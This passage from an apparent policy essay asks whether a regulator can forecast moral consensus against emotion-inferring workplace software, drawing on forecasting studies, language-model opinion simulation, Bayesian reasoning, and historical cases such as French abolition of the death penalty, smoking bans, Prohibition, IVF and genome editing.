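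Other social scientists have done worse. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative gave research teams just over three years of monthly American data on 12 measures and asked them to predict the next 12 months. The measures included life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation, and bias about race and about women's careers. The 86 teams that entered in May 2020 beat all three simple statistical methods (the historical average, a straight-line trend and a random walk) on only one measure. On eight measures, they did no better than 802 members of the public. In a second round that November, covering six months, 120 teams beat all three methods on five measures.

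The tournament took place in the first year of a pandemic, when forecasting was especially hard, and only its measures of bias are close to moral opinion. The regulator can still draw some practical lessons from it. Teams that used past data did better than teams that relied on theory or intuition alone, simple models did better than complicated ones, and teams with a publication on the topic did somewhat better than others. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

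### How fast opinion moves

Strimling and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to 33 moral issues in 94 societies, using surveys that began in the 1980s. Argument advantage, as rated by people in Greece and the United States, had a correlation of 0.63 with worldwide change in opinion. That is a strong result for a theory that leaves out wealth, religion and politics, but more than half of the variation between issues remains unexplained.

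In one clear miss that the researchers discuss, support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell even though the arguments favoured it. They suggest that growing migration may have raised concerns about its social and economic effects, which the theory does not take into account. Their figures also show that the share of people who thought parents beating their children could be justified rose across the 35 countries with data, even though the arguments weighed against it.

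The theory will probably have the same trouble with emotion-inferring software as with immigration, because it treats the arguments on each side as fixed. Critics can now argue that the software is unfair because it misreads some accents. They would lose that argument if vendors fixed the problem, and gain another if employers started using the scores to decide whom to dismiss. Opinion also changes only when there is public debate, and few people are discussing call-centre software. Strimling told Nautilus, in *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective?*, that effective arguments are not enough unless people are discussing the question.

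The speed of change is a further problem for a ten-year forecast. Acceptance of homosexuality rose faster than anything else in the study. On average across 92 countries, the ratio of people who found homosexuality justifiable to people who did not grew by a factor of 1.9 per decade. At that pace, an evenly divided population would be split about 66 to 34 after ten years. Some countries moved faster. But the regulator expects workers who mostly have no view now to be close to a consensus by 2036, so she is predicting a change at least as fast as the fastest one in the study.

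### Why some uses of AI are less acceptable than others

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more impressive figure: people's judgements of five qualities predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in acceptability among 100 uses of AI. The study asked 589 American adults to judge 12 uses each. They ticked whether a use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated lowest, at 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant was rated highest, at 6.01. The researchers left each use out of the calculation when predicting its rating.

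Some of this accuracy may come from people ticking bad qualities for uses they already disliked. To check, the researchers averaged the answers of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, which cancels out much of that bias. The qualities then predicted 46.6 per cent.

The study predicts how ratings differ between uses at a single moment. It could probably tell the regulator where emotion-inferring software would rank today. For uses by organisations, its figures imply that the rating would be about one point higher if 40 per cent of people called a use unnatural instead of 80 per cent, but this estimate comes from comparing different uses. To forecast the software's rating in 2036, the regulator would first have to forecast what people will then find unnatural, risky or dishonest.

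The study contains a hint that opinion may move away from condemnation. People with experience of a use tended to find it more acceptable, even for uses by organisations, which they may not have chosen. Familiarity may make people more accepting, or people who already approve may seek out AI. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* found a similar shift in everyday manners when it compared recent judgments in more than 20 societies with judgments from the early 2000s. A forecaster who knew nothing else about the software should therefore lean towards expecting people to get used to it.

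### Asking language models

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to learn the course of moral change from nine centuries of writing. They trained a separate version of Llama 3, an existing language model, on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to represent people of those times. An AI system then learned from each century's preferences in turn, and the researchers scored how close its values came to those of later centuries. Some versions of the system adopted the latest values, while others projected the trend forward.

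Projecting future values did not reliably score better than following current ones. Under one training method, the best projection scored 29.5 and following current values scored 23.3. Under the other, following current values scored 31.7, the highest score of all, and the best projection scored 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and say their models reflect historical values only to a limited degree. Nearly all the texts were in English, and Llama 3 already reflected modern attitudes before it was trained on medieval texts. The projections also move in steps of a century, so they are of little use in planning for 2036.

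More recent tests use surveys. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to estimate how people in 40 countries had answered ten standard questions in particular years between about 1999 and 2023. The models placed most countries close to their latest surveyed position, though several years behind it. They were worse at estimating change, capturing only part of what had occurred, showing change where there had been little, and rarely reproducing a reversal. The models could have read about these past changes, so there is little reason to trust them more about future ones.

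Larger models may predict changes in moral opinion better, though their accuracy may improve slowly with size. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) had models predict people's 2019 answers to a long-running American survey from the same people's earlier answers. As models got larger, their accuracy improved more slowly on this task than on describing current opinion. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and none of the models was among the leading ones of 2026, so the best systems might do better.

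Simulated respondents can also make opinion appear to change. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, switched sides 8.1 per cent of the time. Simulated people built with existing methods on one model did so 14.9 to 18.1 per cent of the time. A regulator who surveyed such a panel every year could easily mistake this noise for a shift in moral opinion. The paper's method reduced the rate to 7.4 per cent, so this fault looks fixable.

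### What a forecast is worth as evidence

Suppose the regulator finds a good forecaster. How much should a prediction of condemnation change her mind about the software?

Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the software is wrong. She also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the public will condemn it if it is wrong, and a 30 per cent chance if it is not. Out of 1,000 practices like this one, the public would condemn 160 of the 200 that are wrong and 240 of the 800 that are not. If she knew that condemnation was coming, her estimate of the chance that the software is wrong would double to 160 out of 400, or 40 per cent, but the software would still be more likely to be acceptable than not.

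Suppose a real forecaster is right 70 per cent of the time, both when the public will condemn a practice and when it will accept it. Among the 200 wrong practices, he correctly predicts condemnation for 112 of the 160 that the public will condemn and mistakenly predicts it for 12 of the other 40, for a total of 124 predictions of condemnation. Among the 800 practices that are not wrong, the same calculation gives 336 predictions of condemnation, of which 168 are correct and 168 are mistaken.

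| What the regulator learns | Wrong | Not wrong | Chance that the practice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public will certainly condemn it | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| The forecaster predicts condemnation | 124 | 336 | 27% |
| The forecaster predicts acceptance | 76 | 464 | 14% |

A prediction of condemnation therefore raises her estimate only from 20 to about 27 per cent. The precautionary threshold for restricting the software was 10 per cent if the damage was hard to repair and 25 per cent if it was easier. At the 10 per cent threshold she should act whatever the forecaster predicts, while at 25 per cent she should act only if he predicts condemnation. If the threshold were above about 27 per cent, she should wait even if he predicts condemnation.

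The assumed accuracy of 70 per cent is generous. Strimling and colleagues achieved a similar 68 per cent, but they were predicting whether support would rise or fall over about three years. On that measure, correctly predicting a rise from 40 to 43 per cent counts as a success, even though 43 per cent is far from a consensus.

A forecast also adds nothing if it rests on arguments that the regulator had already weighed when she arrived at 20 per cent. This is a problem for the method with the best record, which predicts opinion from the arguments themselves. To be useful to her, a forecast has to draw on something she doesn't know, such as interviews with people who worked under the software for three years.

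### Is later opinion better?

The calculation depends on the assumption that the public is much more likely to condemn a practice if it is wrong (80 per cent) than if it is not (30 per cent). Someone who trusts the public's moral judgment less might choose 60 and 45 per cent. Knowing for certain that the public will condemn the practice would then raise the regulator's estimate to only 25 per cent, and the forecaster's prediction would raise it to 22 per cent.

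The abolition of slavery is the obvious reason to have some faith in the moral views of later generations, who can also learn from experience and hear from people whom earlier generations ignored. Moral argument theory modestly supports this optimism, since it describes people changing their minds when they hear arguments, and nearly everyone thinks harm and fairness matter. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports that Americans with higher cognitive ability tend to favour the positions with an argument advantage. This is some evidence that those positions withstand scrutiny, though intelligent people have also defended many terrible things.

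People judge the past by the values they now hold, so they would see progress whichever direction opinion had taken. ProgressGym describes its framework as neutral about the direction of progress, but it rewards AI systems for matching the moral views of later centuries, so a system that matched a later century's mistakes would score well.

The mechanism in moral argument theory does not guarantee that moral opinion will improve either. Arguments from fairness spread because they can persuade more kinds of people, and an argument can appeal widely without being correct. A person who thinks loyalty or respect for tradition matters morally will see this trend as a gradual loss. In the model, conservatives change sides only because they meet more people on the other side, which has little to do with the quality of anyone's reasons.

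Moral opinion also isn't moving in a single direction. Of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues examined, ten had moved steadily in one direction, seven appeared to have reversed direction, four had barely moved, and the other nineteen were too unclear to classify. They cite evidence that several former Soviet countries returned to more traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s, and that values around the world have diverged in recent decades. This divergence would be hard to explain if later opinion were reliably better, and it is hard to believe that an economic collapse taught people something about morality.

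However, the regulator needs only a reason to think that workers will have learned something about this one product by the time they judge it, not a general theory of moral progress. Workers would learn something about it by seeing colleagues lose bonuses over scores that nobody could explain, but not by resenting their employers in a recession.

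## What happened where law moved before opinion

The labour regulator can learn more about her forecast from earlier cases in which legislators or scientists acted before the public agreed with them. For each, she would want to know what they expected, what they did, whether public opinion changed afterwards, and whether the step could be undone. The ban on blinding lasers is little help, because the diplomats behind it applied a conviction people already held. The cases below are imperfect matches too. The harm was already known when legislators acted on executions in 1981 and on smoking in 2004, so the open question was mainly whether the public would agree. In vitro fertilisation and genome editing are closer to her problem, because they were new and nobody yet knew what harm they would do.

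### The guillotine

On 17 September 1981 Robert Badinter, France's justice minister, asked the National Assembly to abolish the death penalty, and Parliament did so. That morning Le Figaro had published a poll in which 62 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the death penalty and 33 per cent did not. For particularly atrocious crimes, 73 per cent supported it.

According to the Death Penalty Research Unit's *The DPRU honours Robert Badinter (1928-2024)* (2024), Badinter used to predict that the public would need ten to fifteen years after abolition to stop thinking of the death penalty as useful. He also knew that Britain, Canada and Germany had abolished it against majority opinion without provoking a serious campaign to bring it back.

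But Badinter gave the deputies a different justification. In *Abolition de la peine de mort* (1981), he answered the charge of ignoring public opinion by pointing to two elections. François Mitterrand had told voters before they elected him president that he would seek abolition, and every party of the left had then put it in its programme for the parliamentary elections. Badinter mentioned the idea that parliament is a lighthouse for the country, but he relied mostly on this mandate. The mandate was the kind of prior consent Dworkin looked for in adults, although many people must have voted for Mitterrand because of his economic policies.

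Later polls asked different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 1981 | Keep the death penalty? | 62% yes, 33% no |
| May 1991 | Was abolition a good thing? | 41% yes, 50% no |
| 2006 | Restore the death penalty? | 63% against |
| August 2019 | Should France restore it? | 44% yes |
| September 2020 | Should France restore it? | 55% yes |
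| October 2025 | Should France restore it? | 52% yes |

The 1991 figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Many Regret Passing of the Guillotine* (1991). By 2006 Badinter's forecast seemed to have come true, slightly later than he predicted. Badinter (2007) noted in a report to the Senate that the share of French people who opposed restoring the death penalty was the same as the share who had opposed abolishing it in 1981. Opinion has since moved back. In Ipsos bva's *Fractures françaises* (2025), support for restoring the penalty has stayed between 44 and 55 per cent since 2014. Part of the change since 2006 may come from the wording, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, but these numbers hardly show a consensus against the death penalty.

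CSA's *Balise d'opinion* (2026), a poll of 1,001 people in June, found that 68 per cent favoured a referendum on restoring the death penalty for crimes against children. Support was surprisingly high among people aged 18 to 24, at 90 per cent, compared with 54 per cent among those aged 65 or over. Some people who want a referendum might vote against restoration, and the youngest group in a sample that size is small. Still, these young respondents grew up long after the last execution, and they don't seem to have adopted the moral view behind abolition. President Emmanuel Macron warned at the end of June that the debate was "resurfacing in our societies", according to South China Morning Post's *Macron warns against restarting death penalty debate as global executions rise* (2026).

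The French did accept the law. Voters re-elected Mitterrand in 1988, and CNRS News' *The end of the death penalty marked a sharp turn* reports that deputies have filed dozens of requests to reinstate the penalty, none of which has succeeded. The Death Penalty Research Unit, which works with groups that campaign for abolition, found that most supporters of the death penalty in Kenya and Indonesia also said they would accept its end if their government decided on it. Legitimacy requires people to accept decisions they disagree with, but a government can easily mistake that acceptance for the moral agreement that Badinter predicted.

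At first, an ordinary parliamentary majority could have restored the death penalty in France. In 1986 France ratified a European protocol against the death penalty in peacetime. In 2007, when polls were most favourable to abolition, it made abolition even harder to reverse by writing it into the constitution and accepting further treaties.

### Smoking in Irish pubs

Ireland banned smoking in indoor workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. The government argued that secondhand smoke harmed staff, so it did not need to predict a moral judgment, but it did need smokers to tolerate the law. *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support* reports a survey of 769 Irish smokers, conducted shortly before the ban and again eight or nine months after it began. Their support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13 to 46 per cent. Four months into the ban, a survey for the Irish health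 department found that 82 per cent of the public supported it.

Support for smoke-free workplaces also grew in France after its indoor smoking ban. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law*, the share of smokers who wanted no smoking at all inside workplaces rose from 41.5 per cent before the law to 54.3 per cent about a year after it and 68.5 per cent about five years after. Support among non-smokers rose from 52.9 to 73.4 per cent.

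French people changed their minds about the smoking ban within a few years but remained divided over the death penalty for decades. A likely reason is that people experience the effects of a smoking ban themselves. A smoker who expected to lose her evenings in the pub finds that she can still go, that her clothes don't smell and that she can smoke by the door. Abolishing the death penalty changes nothing in most people's daily lives, so they go on judging it by principle or by the latest murder.

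A complete ban on software that infers emotions would be more like abolition in this respect, because workers whose employers never installed it would notice no change when the ban began.

The Irish ban was also easy to reverse. Parliament could have repealed it or exempted pubs, and little would have been lost apart from some publicans' spending on outdoor shelters.

### American Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US constitution, ratified in January 1919, banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks from January 1920. Many states were already dry, and 46 of the 48 eventually ratified the amendment. Its supporters expected agreement to strengthen as a generation grew up without saloons. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped to write the amendment, said it had as much chance of being repealed as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument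 tied to its tail, but it was repealed in 1933.

An early sign of public opposition to Prohibition came in November 1919, when Ohio voters rejected their legislature's ratification of the Eighteenth Amendment by fewer than 500 votes out of about a million. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that a state could not put ratification to a referendum, so the result did not count.

Scientific polling did not exist yet, but the magazine Literary Digest posted ballots on Prohibition to millions of people. About a fifth of those who replied in 1922 wanted repeal, and another two-fifths wanted a weaker law. Support for repeal rose to some 40 per cent by 1930 and more than 70 per cent by 1932. The samples were not representative, and the same method picked the wrong winner of the 1936 presidential election. But the 1932 result was close to the vote in 1933, when states elected conventions to decide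 on repeal and around 73 per cent of voters backed candidates who favoured it.

Americans turned against Prohibition partly because they read about gang murders and poisonous liquor, and watched the police close some bars while taking money from others. The Depression also made the lost taxes and brewery jobs look more valuable. Yet the law did reduce drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level before climbing back to 60 or 70 per cent. Falling use of the software therefore wouldn't by itself show that people had come to share the regulator's view.

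A constitutional amendment is about the hardest kind of ban to reverse in the United States, because only another amendment can undo it. Opponents got one passed because public opinion had moved so far against the ban. If the public had been evenly split, the ban would have stayed in force even though half the country opposed it.

Prohibition was also more restrictive than the Irish law. Irish smokers had to step outside, but Americans had nowhere to buy a legal beer. Dry campaigners had persuaded many people that saloons did harm, then secured a law that also covered a glass of wine with dinner.

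### Babies from the laboratory

Most people today would consider it a mistake to have acted on the early condemnation of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. A 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans thought such techniques went against God's will. In 1971 the physician and ethicist Leon Kass argued that doctors had no right to expose a future child, who could not consent, to unknown risks of deformity. That year Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work of Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, partly on ethical grounds. A legislator who expected the public to condemn IVF could have cited a poll, a serious argument and the decision of a cautious scientific body.

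Edwards and Steptoe carried on with private money, and Louise Brown was born healthy in Oldham on 25 July 1978. Gallup asked Americans about IVF the following month, and 60 per cent were in favour. In 2024, Gallup found that 82 per cent considered IVF morally acceptable and 10 per cent considered it wrong.

Much of the early opposition depended on how the children would turn out. Kass's argument about deformity lost most of its force once they turned out healthy. Objections to destroying embryos do not depend on the children's health, and they have lasted. In the same 2024 poll, 49 per cent found it acceptable to destroy the spare embryos that IVF creates, while 43 per cent thought it wrong. The Catholic Church still rejects the procedure altogether. A forecaster in 1971 would have done much better by separating the two kinds of objection than by counting opponents.

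If every country had banned IVF in 1971, no healthy IVF baby would have been born to change anyone's mind. People would have kept judging the procedure by their fears, and polls might have shown lasting condemnation that seemed to prove the legislators right. If only the United States had banned it, Americans could still have learned from the healthy birth in Oldham, England.

The restrictions that governments did adopt were mostly on funding. From 1975 the US government would not fund IVF research without the approval of an ethics board. The board concluded in 1979 that the research could be acceptable, but the government let the board lapse the next year, so no project could get federal funding until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. No one had decided in 1980 that IVF research was wrong. Officials had meant to review projects case by case, but the requirement became a long ban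 on funding because it had no end date and nobody had a duty to keep the board running.

### Genome editing and "broad societal consensus"

Editing an embryo's genes can change every cell of the resulting child, who can pass the changes on. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on editing human genes. Its organising committee declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in the clinic until researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed application was appropriate.

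Like the 2025 statement on superintelligence, this would hold back a technique until people approved of it. Somebody therefore had to decide when there was a consensus, but the committee did not say who. It noted that governments have authority over research in their own countries and asked the academies to set up a continuing international forum. It did not say how large a majority was needed or whether one country's agreement was enough.

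In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. He had not consulted the public, and China's guidelines already prohibited what he did. More than a hundred Chinese scientists denounced the experiment almost immediately, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

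The births showed that a statement by scientists cannot stop one determined researcher, though it probably made his colleagues' reaction quicker and more united. We cannot tell from the case whether people would condemn heritable editing done well. Critics objected that the girls had no medical need for the change, that the consent forms misled their parents, that He Jiankui worked in secret and that the edits had not come out as planned. Someone who accepted all these criticisms could still approve of a safe edit that spared a child a fatal disease.

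In Pew Research Center surveys of 20 countries, published in 2020, a median of 70 per cent considered it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. Only 14 per cent said the same about making a baby more intelligent. If a consensus is forming, it is about particular uses of gene editing, and it may favour the medical ones.

Several groups have tried to repair the 2015 condition or have quietly loosened it. A 2017 report from the US academies called for continuing public participation but dropped the requirement of consensus. In 2019 Eric Lander and other scientists proposed in Nature that countries promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave notice, discussed the matter internationally and found broad consensus among its own people. The scientists said broad consensus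 meant neither unanimity nor a bare majority, and left national authorities to judge whether it existed. This identifies who decides, but a government that wanted to go ahead would be judging whether its own public agreed.

In 2020 an international commission asked for extensive public dialogue before any country decides, a procedural condition that a government can check. The third summit, held in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time", citing unsolved problems of safety and governance. The law has become the main barrier. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies on the subject in 96 countries, of which 75 prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, a few of them with exceptions. None expressly permitted it. In 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, and a San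 Francisco start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. No one has announced that the consensus called for in 2015 exists, or has the job of doing so.

### Do laws create the agreement that later supports them?

Ely suspected that court rulings help cause the changes in values that judges claim to foresee. Governments sometimes pass laws with the intention of changing values. Before Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2006, its government said it wanted Scots to reject smoking as "an outdated and unfashionable practice", as *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* recounts. If Scots later agreed, that would show the policy had worked, but it would be poor evidence that they had been about to agree anyway.

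In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested how far a ruling can change what people think about same-sex marriage and what they believe other Americans think, which the psychologists call a perceived norm. In an experiment before the US Supreme Court ruled, participants who were told that a favourable decision was likely came to see more public support for same-sex marriage and became somewhat more supportive themselves. Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the ruling of June 2015. Perceived norms shifted towards support, but personal attitudes did not change.

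A ruling can quickly change what people think the majority believes without changing their own views. People who believe they are in the minority often keep quiet. Suppose the regulator bans emotion-inferring software and half of all workers privately think it harmless. If the ban leads them to believe that nearly everybody finds the software degrading, few will defend it, and she will think there is a consensus when there isn't. She could guard against this by asking workers anonymously for their own opinion, and asking separately what they think their colleagues would say. A wide gap between the two answers would suggest that the apparent consensus may not be real.

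Tankard and Paluck followed people for only a short time around the ruling. Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, in *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (2019), used about a million responses from visitors to a research website over twelve years. Bias against gay people was already falling before the law changed. In states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, it then fell about twice as fast. In states that never did so and had the change imposed by the Supreme Court, bias rose after the ruling. This revises the earlier finding, because personal attitudes did change, but in opposite directions depending on who had made the law. The visitors were volunteers, and states that legalised early differed from the rest in many ways, so the law may not have caused all the difference. The result is still a reason for the regulator to prefer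 a vote in parliament to an order of her own.

National support has also proved less secure than it once seemed. Gallup found 60 per cent of Americans in favour of same-sex marriage just before the ruling, 71 per cent in 2023 and 68 per cent in 2025. Among Republicans, support fell from 55 per cent in 2021 to 41 per cent in 2025.

Agreement can be well informed even when a law helped to create it. An Irish smoker who changed her mind after a year of clean air learned something about the ban that she could not have known before it. But a worker who turns against monitoring because she assumes everyone else has turned against it has learned nothing about monitoring. Chwang drew a similar line when he refused to count approval that bypasses a person's reasoning. Polls alone cannot distinguish these cases, so somebody has to ask people why they changed their minds.

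### Cases people remember

Historians and campaigners choose cases like these knowing how they ended, and they remember successes more readily. France had already tried to abolish the death penalty from 1906 to 1908, an attempt that Le Quang Sang (2002), in *L'abolition de la peine de mort en France*, calls a missed appointment. During the attempt, a man murdered a young girl in Paris, the president spared him the guillotine, and the newspaper Le Petit Parisien invited its readers to vote on the death penalty. More than a million of them, about 77 per cent, wanted to keep it. In December 1908 the deputies rejected abolition by 330 votes to 201. Badinter blamed a violent press campaign and the deputies' lack of courage. Anyone in 1908 who had forecast a consensus against executions within fifteen years would have been wrong, although people now tell the story as a prelude to abolition in 1981.

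Opinion may also change without the law. Gallup found that American support for the death penalty fell from 80 per cent in 1994 to 53 per cent in 2024, although the country as a whole never abolished it. In Britain, which stopped executing murderers in the 1960s, support fell from about 75 per cent in 1986 to 48 per cent in 2014, according to the British Social Attitudes survey. Someone who looked only at Britain might attribute the decline to abolition, even though support also fell in the United States. The Irish smoking study has a better design than most because it also followed 416 smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet, but it covers less than a year under the ban.

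Whether a forecast looks right can depend on when someone checks it. Badinter's forecast was wrong in 1991, ten years after the abolition of the death penalty, and looked right in 2006. By 2020 a majority wanted the death penalty back.
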